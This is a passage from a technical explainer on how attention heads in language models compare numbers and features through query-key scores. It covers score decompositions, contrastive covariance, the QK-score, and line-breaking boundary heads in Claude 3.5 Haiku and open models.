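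Their test over the whole vocabulary gave a more favourable result. For each token, they gave the query side its output direction and scored it against the key-side encoding of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the token's own encoding scored highest. The match was weaker when they gave the query side the token's input encoding instead, so the head does not just match similar vectors. But each idealised input in this test contains a single token and no context, and the split for John and Mary shows that real inputs contain more.

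A contrast can also compare a position with its strongest competitor. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, define

M = log(weight on the first token) − log(largest weight on any other token)

and point out that this equals a difference of scores within one query. They altered the residual streams after layer 1 of Qwen2.5 in two opposite ways and compared the attention in layer 2. One alteration gave the first token on average 0.021 less weight than the other, and the effect had this sign for 48 of 50 prompts. Changes in M and changes in the weight agreed in sign for 97.7% of the pairs of prompt and head, but their correlation was only 0.54.

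The agreement in sign is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yang and Song calculate M from the same weights it is supposed to explain. When the first token gains on its strongest competitor, its weight nearly always rises. Their comparison with the first token's value vector is more useful. The vector's length changed in the same direction as the weight in only 33.9% of cases, so the edit appears to have acted on the query-key side. The correlation is probably modest because of the softmax, where a weight already close to 1 barely increases when the contrast rises further.

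### Removing the averages can remove the subtraction

A related technique subtracts an average query from every query and an average key from every key. Write q = q̄ + q̃ and k = k̄ + k̃, where the bar marks the average and the tilde what is left over. Then

q·k = q̄·k̄ + q̃·k̄ + q̄·k̃ + q̃·k̃

The first term is a constant. The second depends only on the query, so it cancels when you subtract one key's score from another's for the same query. The third favors some keys regardless of the query, and the fourth is the interaction between the query and the key.

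*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied this to heads in the language model Chinchilla that attend to the letter of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. It averaged each term over 1,024 prompts, and each of the four letters was correct in a quarter of them. Only the interaction term appeared to identify the correct letter, which rules out the possibility that the keys alone mark the right answer.

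Centring and keeping only the interaction term is a good way to find a head that matches things, but it misses a head that subtracts numbers. For the subtracting head, with query (a, 1) and key (1, −b), the leftover query is (a − ā, 0) and the leftover key is (0, −(b − b̄)), so their dot product is always 0. The other three terms, ā − b̄, a − ā and −(b − b̄), add up to the full difference a − b. A difference has no interaction because it is the sum of one part that depends only on a and another that depends only on b.

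### Score change between two runs

Suppose a researcher changes the prompt, and a score changes from q·k to q′·k′. The change could come from the query, from the key, or from both:

q′·k′ − q·k = q·(k′ − k) + (q′ − q)·k + (q′ − q)·(k′ − k)

The first term is what would have happened if only the key had changed, and the second if only the query had. The third appears only when both change. To get rid of it, one can share it equally between the other two, by multiplying each change by the average of the other vector over the two runs:

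q′·k′ − q·k = (k′ − k)·(q + q′)/2 + (q′ − q)·(k + k′)/2

Keeping the third term separate is more informative when the question is about subtraction. Let the numbers go from (7, 5) to (9, 3), and compare the subtracting head with one that multiplies:

| Head | Score before | Score after | Key part | Query part | Joint part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts: a − b | 2 | 6 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Multiplies: a × b | 35 | 27 | −14 | +10 | −4 |

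The joint part is 0 for the subtracting head for every a and b. This alone does not prove subtraction, because any sum of a function of a and a function of b, such as a + b, would also have a joint part of 0. In a subtraction, the query part must also increase per unit of a by the same amount that the key part decreases per unit of b.

A change in one score may leave the attention weights unchanged, because the query's other scores may change by the same amount. To explain a change in attention, a researcher has to apply the split to the difference between two of the query's scores, replacing k with k₁ − k₂ throughout. Yang and Song's change in M is a change in such a difference, though the strongest competitor may be a different token in each run. In rotary models the two tokens should also stay the same distance apart in both prompts, or part of the change will come from their positions.

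Another way to produce the second run is to edit only the query or only the keys. McDougall and colleagues did this to check how much of copy suppression their idealised inputs had captured. They chose the 5% of cases where the head mattered most to the prediction, and edited the two tokens it attended to most in each. They first reduced the key input at those tokens to its component along the token's own encoding. The attention weight on the tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. With a richer substitute, taken from a run where each position could attend only to itself and the start of the text, the median fall was 0.06. They then left the keys alone and reduced the query to its component along the attended token's output direction, and the weight again fell a lot in many cases. So the head uses information from both sides beyond the token's identity. But these results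 are changes in weight, and the same change in score produces a larger or smaller fall depending on where the weight started.

Kamath and colleagues take the split further than whole queries and keys by assigning scores to pairs of features. A study of introspection uses the split into a key part and a query part. Both studies come up again in the discussion of the heads that check statements for a match.

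### Contrastive covariance

All the measures so far reduce a query and a key to a single number. Lee and colleagues wanted to know which directions inside the two vectors produce the number. Their method looks for a feature that a head matches, such as the category "fruit", and works as follows:

1. Take a query that is looking for some value of the feature. Pair it with a key that has this value (the positive pair) and with a key that has a different value (the negative pair). Everything else about the two keys should be the same on average.
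2. For each pair, form the matrix q kᵀ, which contains the product of every entry of the query with every entry of the key.
3. Average these matrices over many positive pairs to get C⁺, and over many negative pairs to get C⁻.
4. Subtract: ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻. Whatever is common to both kinds of pair cancels.
5. Apply a singular value decomposition to ΔC. This breaks the matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, and gives each pair a strength.
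6. Keep as many pairs as it takes to account for 99% of the total squared strength. Their number is the rank of the feature, meaning how many dimensions it takes up in the head.

A small example shows the cancellation. Let the feature z be +1 or −1 equally often, let the query be (z, 2), the matching key (z, 1) and the non-matching key (−z, 1). Averaged over both values of z, C⁺ has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and C⁻ has the rows (−1, 0) and (0, 2). Their difference has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). The second entries of the query and key, which together add 2 to every score, cancel, which leaves one direction on the query side and one on the key side.

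The dot product q·k is the sum of the diagonal entries of q kᵀ, so the diagonal entries of ΔC add up to the average score contrast between a matching and a non-matching key. In the example, the scores are 3 and 1, so the contrast is 2. ΔC also contains many off-diagonal entries, which are products that don't enter the score.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single attention heads trained on an artificial task with known answers. Each head received 16 vectors, each containing two hidden variables and one of ten labels, mixed by random matrices. Another vector contained the hidden variables of one of the 16, mixed by different matrices, and the head had to find the matching vector and output its label. The heads were right about 99% of the time, except in the hardest setting, where accuracy was about 85%.

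The method recovered the correct rank of both variables as long as the head had enough dimensions for the two together. To check whether it also found the right directions, Lee and colleagues swapped the relevant components of two keys and left the query unchanged, so any change in the scores came from the keys. Swapping the components for both variables moved all the attention from the original vector to the other one. Swapping random components of the same dimension moved much less attention. This control is less useful when the two variables nearly fill the head, because a random swap then exchanges almost the whole key.

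When the two variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head represented them in shared directions, and the method could no longer separate them. Attention probably still works in this case because the right key only needs a higher score than the others going into the softmax.

**Language models.** Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct, starting with filter heads, which attend to the list items that belong to a requested category. For each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, ΔC had rank 1. Exchanging the keys' components in the resulting five-dimensional space moved attention from items of one category to items of another much more effectively than a random exchange did. It did not move all of the attention, so the heads must also use something that the method missed.

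Their other case was a set of prompts that put nine objects in nine boxes and ask where one of them is. Earlier work had suggested that models find the box in two ways at once, by its position in the list and by the object paired with it. Lee and colleagues found both kinds of information in the same heads. Position took up 2 or 3 dimensions, and the identity of the object took up 9 or 10. Swapping either one moved part of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

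They also divided each score among these features by splitting the query into a part in the order directions, a part in the identity directions and a remainder. Because the score is linear in the query, the scores from the three parts add up to the full score. In their example, identity contributed more than order, perhaps only because it has more dimensions, and some of the score remained unexplained. The split also showed that order added some score to box B and identity added some to box A, though both were the wrong boxes. This would be easy to miss after the softmax. Where the order and identity directions overlap, the result depends on which set one removes first.

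The method requires the researcher to know what feature to look for, but the model may divide things up differently. In the artificial task, for example, heads with enough room split each variable into smaller independent pieces. The mathematical derivation also assumes that the features vary independently and average to zero, which is hard to arrange for numbers because their size is tied to how many digits they have. Finally, stretching queries and shrinking keys along only some directions can change the singular values, though not the rank or the diagonal sum. The 99% cut-off and the division of scores therefore partly depend on choices that make no difference to the model.

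Lee and colleagues tested the method only on features that either match or don't, never on order or difference, so applying it to subtraction needs care. Suppose one applied it to the subtracting head, using queries with a = 7 and a = 57, and counting a key as positive if b is 2 less than a and as negative if b is 2 more. ΔC then has the rows (0, 128) and (0, 4). Its diagonal adds up to 4, which is the correct difference between the scores of 2 and −2. But the largest entry by far pairs the query entry that holds a with the key entry that holds b. The head never multiplies those two; it multiplies the key's b only by the query's constant 1. The method would return the right direction for b in the keys, and swapping keys along it would shift attention as expected. On the query side, however, it would return almost exactly the direction of a, so a researcher could easily conclude, wrongly,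 that the head matches a against b.

### The QK-score, taken before rotation

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, use a score that the model never computes, which they call the QK-score. They give a model a multiple-choice question and, for one attention head, take the dot product between the query of the last token and the key at the end of each answer option. They use both vectors as they are before rotary encoding, so that an option's place in the list does not affect the score. They treat the option with the highest score as the head's answer.

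Since only the ranking of the options matters, this amounts to comparing their scores without the effect of position. The resulting ranking can differ from the one the model uses. Suppose two options have QK-scores of 1 and 0.8. At their actual positions, the positional encoding rotates the first key by 60 degrees relative to the query and leaves the second aligned with it. The real scores are then 0.5 and 0.8, so the head attends more to the second option.

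As a way of reading answers out of a model, the QK-score often works very well. Tulchinskii and colleagues picked the best head on 5% of each dataset and tested it on the rest, without giving the model any worked examples in the prompt:

| Model and dataset | Accuracy of the model's own answer | Accuracy of one head's QK-score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1-8B, HellaSwag | 39.2% | 64.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B, MMLU | 59.1% | 62.5% |
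| LLaMA 3.1-70B, HaluDialogue | 18.9% | 68.7% |
| LLaMA 3-70B, MMLU | 75.3% | 74.5% |

The largest gaps may come partly from the question format. Every question included the options "None of the above" and "I don't know", which were never correct, so a model that often chose them would score badly even if it could have answered correctly without them.

Better accuracy does not show that the head performs the comparison. Earlier layers could already have worked out the answer and put it in the last token's query, so that the head only has to find the option that fits. In Tulchinskii and colleagues' simplest task, the model has to find the option that repeats a given word. This is a clear case of matching, and the 20 best heads in LLaMA 3.1-8B got at least 99.5% of the English questions right. On real exam questions, it is harder to say what the head matches with what.

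Tulchinskii and colleagues also set the outputs of the best heads to zero, using the removal of equally many random heads as a control, and the model's accuracy fell almost to chance. This shows that the model needs these heads, but not that it needs the QK-score, because the heads affect the model through their rotated scores and their outputs. Attention weights were a less reliable way to find such heads. When the researchers ranked heads by how much attention they paid to the options and how much that attention varied between options, one of the best heads came near the top, but so did others that were poor at picking the right answer.

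### What the scores add to the weights, and what they leave out

The score contrast is the safest measure for a claim about comparison, and the others are most useful when tied back to it. It distinguishes a score difference of 10 from one of 50, even when both give an attention weight of almost 1. Splitting the change in score contrast between two runs into a query part and a key part shows whether the number at the query or the number at the key was responsible, which no single set of weights can show. Contrastive covariance and the grid of components then help locate the relevant information and identify which earlier parts of the model put it there. Vector distance adds no information beyond the scores and can reverse their ranking.

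None of these measurements covers what the head does after it attends to a token. In the sentence about John and Mary, other heads that attend to "John" make the model more likely to write the name, while head 7 of layer 10 makes it less likely. The difference is in the OV circuit, which McDougall and colleagues had to examine separately. They found that for 84.70% of the vocabulary, attending to a token put it among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most. They then limited the head to suppressing the tokens it attends to, and only where the model was already predicting them strongly. This preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's output. Simplifying only the choice of tokens preserved 95.2%, and simplifying only what the head writes preserved 81.1%, so most of what their account misses seems to be in what the head writes.

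These measures also leave out the MLPs. The head that Hindupur and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct attends to the first of two numbers whatever its value. Its score contrast should therefore favour that position by about the same margin for (60, 10) as for (3, 10), which would leave little score change to divide into a key part and a query part. The neurons that determine which number is larger come later, and they read a residual stream that does not contain the queries and keys.

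## The case that attention scores compare numbers: line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Unlike the head in Qwen2.5, some heads in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku have scores that rise and fall with the difference between two numbers. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how these heads help determine where the model ends a line of text. This is the best-documented case of a numerical comparison inside the QK circuit.

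### The task

Emails, source code and scanned articles often have lines of limited width. A model that continues such a text has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit. The text doesn't include the limit, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. The model also has no direct access to characters, because its input is a list of token numbers.

In one of the study's prompts, the lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line so far, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word, "aluminum", and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should break the line first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

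This takes two comparisons. The model has to work out that 50 − 42 = 8 characters remain, and then compare 8 with the length of the next word. The first comparison happens in the attention scores.

The residual stream at the current token contains the number of characters used so far on the current line (the count), and the residual stream at each earlier line break contains the width of the line it ended. Because these numbers are at different positions, the model needs attention to bring them together. Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

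### Counts on a curve

After layer 1, a linear probe, which is a simple readout trained on the model's internal states, predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. This is consistent with the simplest way to store a count, which is along one direction of the residual stream, with larger counts further out. But a linear probe can also succeed when the counts lie on a curve that advances steadily in some direction.

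To find the shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 average vectors. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. It took six directions to capture 95% of the variation among the averages, whereas a straight line would need only one. In the first three directions, the averages formed a curve like a helix.

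Such a shape is called a manifold, which is a space that looks flat up close but may curve overall, like a circle or the surface of a sphere. This one is one-dimensional because a single number, the count, determines a point's position on it.

Bending the curve makes it easier to tell neighbouring counts apart. On a straight line, 150 counts need either very small steps or very long vectors, and the rescaling before each layer undoes much of the benefit of long vectors. On a curve that winds through several dimensions, all the vectors can have a similar length and still be well separated. The model's count is still noisy, and probes trained to pick out the exact count after layer 1 were typically off by about five characters.

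Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the character counting. One head in layer 0 attends to the previous line break for roughly the first four tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. It estimates the count from an average token length of about four characters and corrects for longer or shorter tokens. Other heads make this shift at different distances from the line break. Five heads in layer 0 together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads across both layers reach 0.97. The line break is an attention sink for these heads, but its attention weight carries information about how far the line has run, so excluding it as uninformative would hide part of the counting.

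### A head that turns one curve onto the other

Gurnee and colleagues found the heads that do the comparing by using an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal features that contributed to a prediction. One head activated features that respond when a line is nearly full, so they called it a boundary head.

They then trained probes for each possible count and each possible line width, which gave a direction in the residual stream for every value. They multiplied the count directions by the head's W_Q and the width directions by its W_K, as the head does with the residual stream, and compared the results. Before the multiplication, the cosine between a count direction and a width direction was at most about 0.25, and was highest where the two numbers were equal. Afterwards, the highest cosines were close to 1, and each count best matched a slightly larger width. A different head, chosen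 at random from the same layer, produced almost no pattern.

The boundary head's score for a line break is highest when the count is a little below the width. The count at which the score peaks changes with the width, so the head can't just be attending to the last line break whenever it is a certain number of tokens away. If it were, its attention would peak at the same distance in narrow and wide lines.

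The cosine of 1 is weaker evidence than it seems because, as explained above, the cosine between queries and keys can change while every score stays the same. The attention weights provide a check that avoids this problem. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the share of attention that the boundary heads give to the line break. It peaked at a different number of remaining characters for each head, as they had predicted from the matrices.

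### The same comparison on a circle

A simplified model shows how a rotation can compare two numbers. Place each number n on a circle at an angle of 2n degrees, so that counts up to 150 take up 300 of the 360 degrees. Let a be the count and b the line width, with angles θa and θb. The residual stream at the current token contains (cos θa, sin θa), and the one at the line break contains (cos θb, sin θb). W_Q rotates its input by an angle δ, and W_K leaves its input as it is. Leaving out the division by √d, the score is

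q · k = cos(θa + δ) cos θb + sin(θa + δ) sin θb = cos(θa − θb + δ)

With δ = 10 degrees, the score reaches its maximum of 1 when θb is 10 degrees ahead of θa, which means five characters remain. Here are three pairs of numbers:

| Count a | Width b | Remaining | Query | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 8 | (−0.070, 0.998) | (−0.174, 0.985) | 0.995 |
| 92 | 100 | 8 | (−0.970, −0.242) | (−0.940, −0.342) | 0.995 |
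| 42 | 100 | 58 | (−0.070, 0.998) | (−0.940, −0.342) | −0.276 |

The first two pairs have quite different queries and keys, but the same score. None of these vectors contains the number 8. The query depends only on a and the key only on b, so nothing inside the head represents a − b until the dot product, which is a single number. (Whether such a score deserves the name subtraction is a separate question, taken up later.)

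In the earlier subtracting head, with query (a, 1) and key (1, −b), a cancels in the softmax unless there is a fixed alternative. The circle also avoids this problem, because the cosine doesn't split into a sum of a part for a and a part for b. Suppose a text has two line breaks, one after a line of 50 characters and one after a line of 100. At a = 42 their scores are 0.995 and −0.276, and at a = 92 they are −0.070 and 0.995. The higher score moves from the first line break to the second, whereas the (a, 1) head would score the same one higher at every a. If all the lines have the same width, the scores of the line breaks rise and fall together, so a can only change their total weight relative to other tokens.

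Gurnee and colleagues argue that a one-dimensional code could not do this, because the product of a one-dimensional query and a one-dimensional key keeps growing, with no natural threshold. Their argument doesn't apply to the (a, 1) head, which uses a constant as a second dimension. But that head's score also has no peak, because it keeps changing in one direction as the line fills up, so no head of this kind could respond specifically to five remaining characters.

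A single circle gives a broad peak. If the number of remaining characters is 15 away from the preferred five, the score is still 0.866. Adding two more circles and averaging the three cosines lowers the score at that distance to 0.455. On the added circles, each character takes up 4 and 6 degrees, and the head rotates by 20 and 30 degrees, respectively. Three circles need six dimensions, about as many as Haiku's count curve occupies.

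The average of the three cosines falls to −0.44 when the distance is off by 37 characters, then climbs back to about 0.02 at 63. The similarities between Haiku's count vectors also fall and rebound, which the study calls ringing. The original web version, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), has an appendix that fits Haiku's curve with waves like these. The waves captured at most 10% less of the curve's variation than the same number of principal components, which are the best possible directions for capturing it. The appendix also proves that a curve built from such waves has a linear map that moves every point to the next one. Most strongly bent curves have no such map, and without one a head could not shift all the counts by the same amount.

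Haiku's curve differs from the circle model, in which every character takes up the same angle. Haiku's features for particular character counts cover wider ranges as the counts get larger, so the model distinguishes large counts less finely. The pairs (42, 50) and (142, 150) should therefore produce similar but not identical scores.

### Several heads, then the length of the next word

The circle head gives the same score, 0.995, for eight remaining characters as for two, because both are three away from five, where its score peaks. A second head with δ = 30 degrees, whose score peaks at 15 remaining characters, gives 0.970 for eight and 0.899 for two. The scores from the two heads together can therefore distinguish the cases.

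Haiku has the same problem and a similar solution. A single boundary head produces much the same output for 5 remaining characters as for 17, but the model has several boundary heads in the same layer, each with its own offset. The first head's output varies most between 0 and 10 and between 15 and 20 remaining characters, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each head writes almost entirely along a single direction, and the sum of their outputs is a curve in two dimensions on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Other layers contain similar groups of about three heads.

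So a vector does represent the difference, but only after attention. The boundary heads take a count and a width as input, and their outputs, added to the residual stream, represent how many characters remain.

The second comparison, with the length of the next word, happens near the end of the model, about 90% of the way through the layers. There, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next token vary along nearly perpendicular directions. When the two vectors are added, a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues fitted this boundary to average vectors in three dimensions. On real text, it ranked a token that came before a line break above one that did not 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from wrong guesses about the next word. The researchers also think the decision must involve more than this comparison,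 because many words consist of several tokens.

This later comparison uses addition in the residual stream followed by a threshold, and no attention score needs to depend on it. One model can therefore contain both kinds of comparison, and finding one is little help in locating the next.

### What the interventions rule out

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether Haiku uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions that contain it in one early layer and compared this with deleting the same number of random directions. Deleting the count directions made the model's predictions much worse, but only where the next token was a line break. This shows that Haiku uses the count and that the deletion did not damage the model in general.

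A model could still need those directions for some reason other than the number they contain, so the researchers changed the number. In the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average vector for a count of 42 and added the average vector for another count, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted the edit to six dimensions.

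They repeated both experiments on the two-dimensional representation of the characters remaining. Again, deleting it mattered only before line breaks, and replacing one value with another raised or lowered the probability of a break. Later layers therefore use the output of the boundary heads.

These edits show that the model uses the count that goes into the comparison and the estimate that comes out of it, but none of them changes the boundary heads' scores directly. The edits to the prompt also changed the count without changing the width, so they can't establish by themselves that the model responds to the difference between the two. The evidence for the comparison itself comes from the weight matrices, the attention curves and a split of the score into pairs of features. In the aluminum prompt, the leading key feature was for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters, and the leading query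 feature was for a current count of 35 to 50. A direct test would change the count while holding the boundary heads' attention weights at their old values. If the comparison takes place in the scores, the estimate of the remaining characters should stay the same.

The weight matrices make it unlikely that an earlier component computes the difference and the boundary heads only read the result. W_Q and W_K align counts with slightly larger widths, and a head that received the difference already computed would not need that alignment.

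Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to predict a failure, which they compare to a visual illusion. Some counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one. In records of changes to computer code, they attend instead to "@@", where a new count may have to start. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, the heads attended partly to it, and the model stopped predicting the line break properly.

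Inserting odd characters might disrupt any prediction, so the researchers tried 180 different pairs in the same places. Without an insertion, the probability of a line break was 0.79. Most pairs reduced it moderately and left the line break as the top prediction. A few reduced it drastically, and these were mostly pairs that occur in code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to reduce the probability more. These differences rule out the explanation that all odd characters have the same effect.

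The illusion also worked when the researchers asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter. It tended to pick the one containing "@@", whichever order the options came in. But if the text *after* the "@@" was longer than the alternative, the model picked the alternative, as one would expect if it starts counting at the "@@". This is good evidence about where the counts come from but weaker evidence about the boundary heads, because a wrong count would cause errors with any method of comparison.

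### The search in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so other researchers cannot inspect its boundary heads. They can look for the same mechanism in models with public weights. Several groups have found the counting curve in those models, but there have been far fewer tests of the comparison.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) used documents wrapped at 150 characters and measured how often a model predicted the line breaks, and how well a linear probe could read the count from its internal states:

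| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best layer for the probe | R² of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 11 | 0.868 |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 6 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 5 | 0.852 |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (range over four sizes) | 6 | 0.363 |

Pythia-410m did far better than the largest GPT-2, which has several times as many parameters, so size doesn't explain the differences. T-Tech suspects the training data matter more. The best layers come later than in Haiku, where the count is already clear after layer 1.

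In most of these models, the average vectors for the different counts again form a helix. In Llama 3.1-8B, the best-fitting helix makes a full turn about every 155 characters, or about 2.3 degrees per character, close to the 2 degrees in the circle model above. The full turn is also close to the line length of 150 characters, but this may partly be a product of the method, since the principal components of points along almost any smooth curve look like waves that fit the range of the data. Measuring the same model on lines of several widths would help settle this.

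T-Tech's probes show only that the count is present. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1-8B uses the count. Deleting the three directions that contain the helix made the model break lines much further from the right place, while deleting three random directions had almost no effect.

Todd and colleagues also tried to improve the helix. Llama's first line break in a text was off by 13.5 characters on average. They trained a small add-on to bring the counts closer to a perfect helix, without training it on line breaks, and the error fell to 7.3. But when they copied just the cleaner helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so the training must have changed something else that matters. Llama depends on the helix, but noise in those three dimensions is not the main reason for its mistakes.

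A model may have a count without having heads that compare it with a width. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari studies a small transformer trained on line breaks. A curve of counts formed at the same time as the model learned to predict the breaks, and deleting the curve did more damage later in training. But every line in the training text had the same width, so the model could learn that width as a constant and never had to compare two quantities in its input.

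The closest match to the boundary heads comes from Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write a sentence of a fixed length ending in a given word, and found a group of components that compares the current position with the target length and estimates how much remains. They describe its geometry as identical to a pattern already known from another company's frontier model on a different task. They also found that Llama uses the same components in other tasks, including some where it has to infer the target from context. The result is important because it extends the mechanism to a model with public weights and to tasks beyond line breaking. It is not fully independent, though, since two of the three authors also led the Haiku study.

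### Ordinal tasks in Gemma-2 and Qwen3

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar geometry in four other ordered quantities: how deeply brackets are nested, how far a line of Python code is indented, the row and column of a cell in a table, and the size of a number in ordinary text. They studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B.

Bracket depth and table columns most resembled Haiku's character count. In the middle and later layers, one direction captured more than 90% of the variation between their average vectors. Indentation needed two or three directions, and the size of numbers needed four or five, with no clear order along them. Bassi and Tomar suggest that a curve is tidier when the model can read the quantity fairly directly from the current token. Haiku's character count doesn't fit this explanation well, because the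 count depends on every token since the last line break.

To find heads like the boundary heads, they took the average vector for each value, multiplied it by a head's W_Q, and checked whether the distances between the values changed. Their twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the distances before and after. The highest twist score of any head was:

| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
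|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
| Indentation | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table rows | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
| Size of a number | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

Qwen scored high for both indentation and numbers, but in different ways. In the heads with the most twist for indentation, the values stayed roughly in order along the main direction, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77. In the heads with the most twist for numbers, the correlation was at most 0.23, so those heads rearranged the values without keeping them in order.

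The twist score would not detect the head in the circle model. A rotation leaves the distances between points on the circle unchanged, so the correlation is 1 and the twist score is 0. The low scores in Gemma are therefore not evidence against boundary heads. High scores are also hard to interpret, because stretching queries and shrinking keys along some directions, as described earlier, can change the twist score without changing any attention score.

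A more basic limitation is that the twist score uses only W_Q. Gurnee and colleagues sent counts through W_Q and widths through W_K, and inferred a comparison because the two lined up at an offset. Bassi and Tomar's tasks involve one quantity at a time, so a head has no second curve to line up with the first.

Bassi and Tomar's interventions are similarly limited. In Qwen3-4B, they replaced the internal state's component along the three main directions for indentation with the component from a token at another indentation level. A probe's accuracy fell from 0.90 to about 0.38, while changing the state along three random directions had no effect. This shows that the information is concentrated in those three main directions but, as they acknowledge, not that the model's own output depends on them.

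Bassi and Tomar found no ordered curve for numbers in text, which raises doubts about how far the line-breaking mechanism extends, because a head can slide one set of values along another only if both lie on such a curve. Their result would fit with Hindupur and colleagues' failure to find a rotation of this kind when Qwen2.5 compares two written numbers. But Bassi and Tomar grouped the numbers by order of magnitude, so 100 and 900 counted as the same value. Averaging over such broad groups could hide a curve that distinguishes 5 from 7.

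## The case that attention heads check statements and intentions for a match

Haiku's boundary heads compare two numbers because their query and key matrices align character counts with slightly larger line widths. The same arithmetic could align any two kinds of information, such as a fruit and its colour, and a head that did this would score a sentence by whether its parts fit together. Kamath and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that seem to do this. Anthropic's work on introspection raises the possibility that such heads also compare a word the model has written with the word it was about to write, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

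### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a residual stream as a sum of a few features from a large set, plus an error. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Suppose the residual stream at the query position is a sum of features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the one at the key position is a sum of features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ. Leaving out the √d, the score is

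s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + terms with biases and errors

where W = W_Qᵀ W_K. Each term in the double sum is a QK attribution, meaning the amount that one pair of features adds to the score. McDougall and colleagues' grid for the sentence about John and Mary used the same algebra, but it paired the outputs of whole components, which can each contain many features.

In this example with invented numbers, the query comes from the last word of "The color of a banana is yellow", and the key comes from "banana". The query side has a feature for yellow with strength 2 and one for color words in general with strength 1. The key side has a banana feature with strength 3 and a noun feature with strength 1.

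| Query feature | Key feature | Contribution if the word is "yellow" | Contribution if it is "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular colour | Banana | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 3 × (−0.5) = −3 |
| Particular colour | Noun | 0 | 0 |
| Any colour word | Banana | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Any colour word | Noun | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total score | | 3.5 | −2.5 |

One pair of features accounts for the whole drop of 6. If the head can also attend to a position with a fixed score of 0, its weight on "banana" falls from 0.97 to 0.08.

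A list of such terms explains an attention score but not an attention weight. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including negative ones, but they still have to search by hand for the terms that keep a head from attending elsewhere. Anything the autoencoder fails to capture ends up in the error terms, which have no label.

The method can reveal when a head that seems to compare is only looking something up. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. The heads that fetched the answer attended to the tokens of the 1945 option, as they would if they compared each option with the question. But the deciding feature on the key side represented correct answers. Part of the query-side contribution came from a constant bias, so these heads always favour correct answers, and do so more strongly when the prompt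 calls for a choice. Steering the correct-answer feature on the options' tokens changed the model's answer. Some earlier step had therefore already marked 1945 as correct, and the heads found that mark. Kamath and colleagues couldn't work out how the model had marked it, because the error terms hid the relevant inputs.

### Concordance and discordance heads

The term "concordance head" appears to come from the same paper. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red" it answered "No". They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and then match it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

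The researchers found two sets of heads that attend from the colour word back to "banana". The concordance heads carry information between the two words when the statement is right, and the discordance heads do so when it is wrong. The feature pair for yellow and banana raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered those of the discordance heads, while the pair for red and banana did the reverse. The concordance heads activate a feature for plausible properties of things, and the discordance heads activate one for discordant statements. Later features turn these into "Yes" or "No".

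Here the key contains only the fruit and the query contains only the colour, so the verdict depends on both, whereas in the World War II question the key already contained the verdict. This is a comparison in the broad sense but not a test for equality, since yellow and banana are different things that go together. How well two words go together is also not quite the same as whether a sentence about them is true.

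To test this account, Kamath and colleagues took the yellow prompt and edited only the query-side input to these heads, adding one "red" feature and subtracting one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No", even with moderate edits. The edit did not change the information at "banana", so the flip must have come through the attention scores. The line-breaking study has no equivalent experiment.

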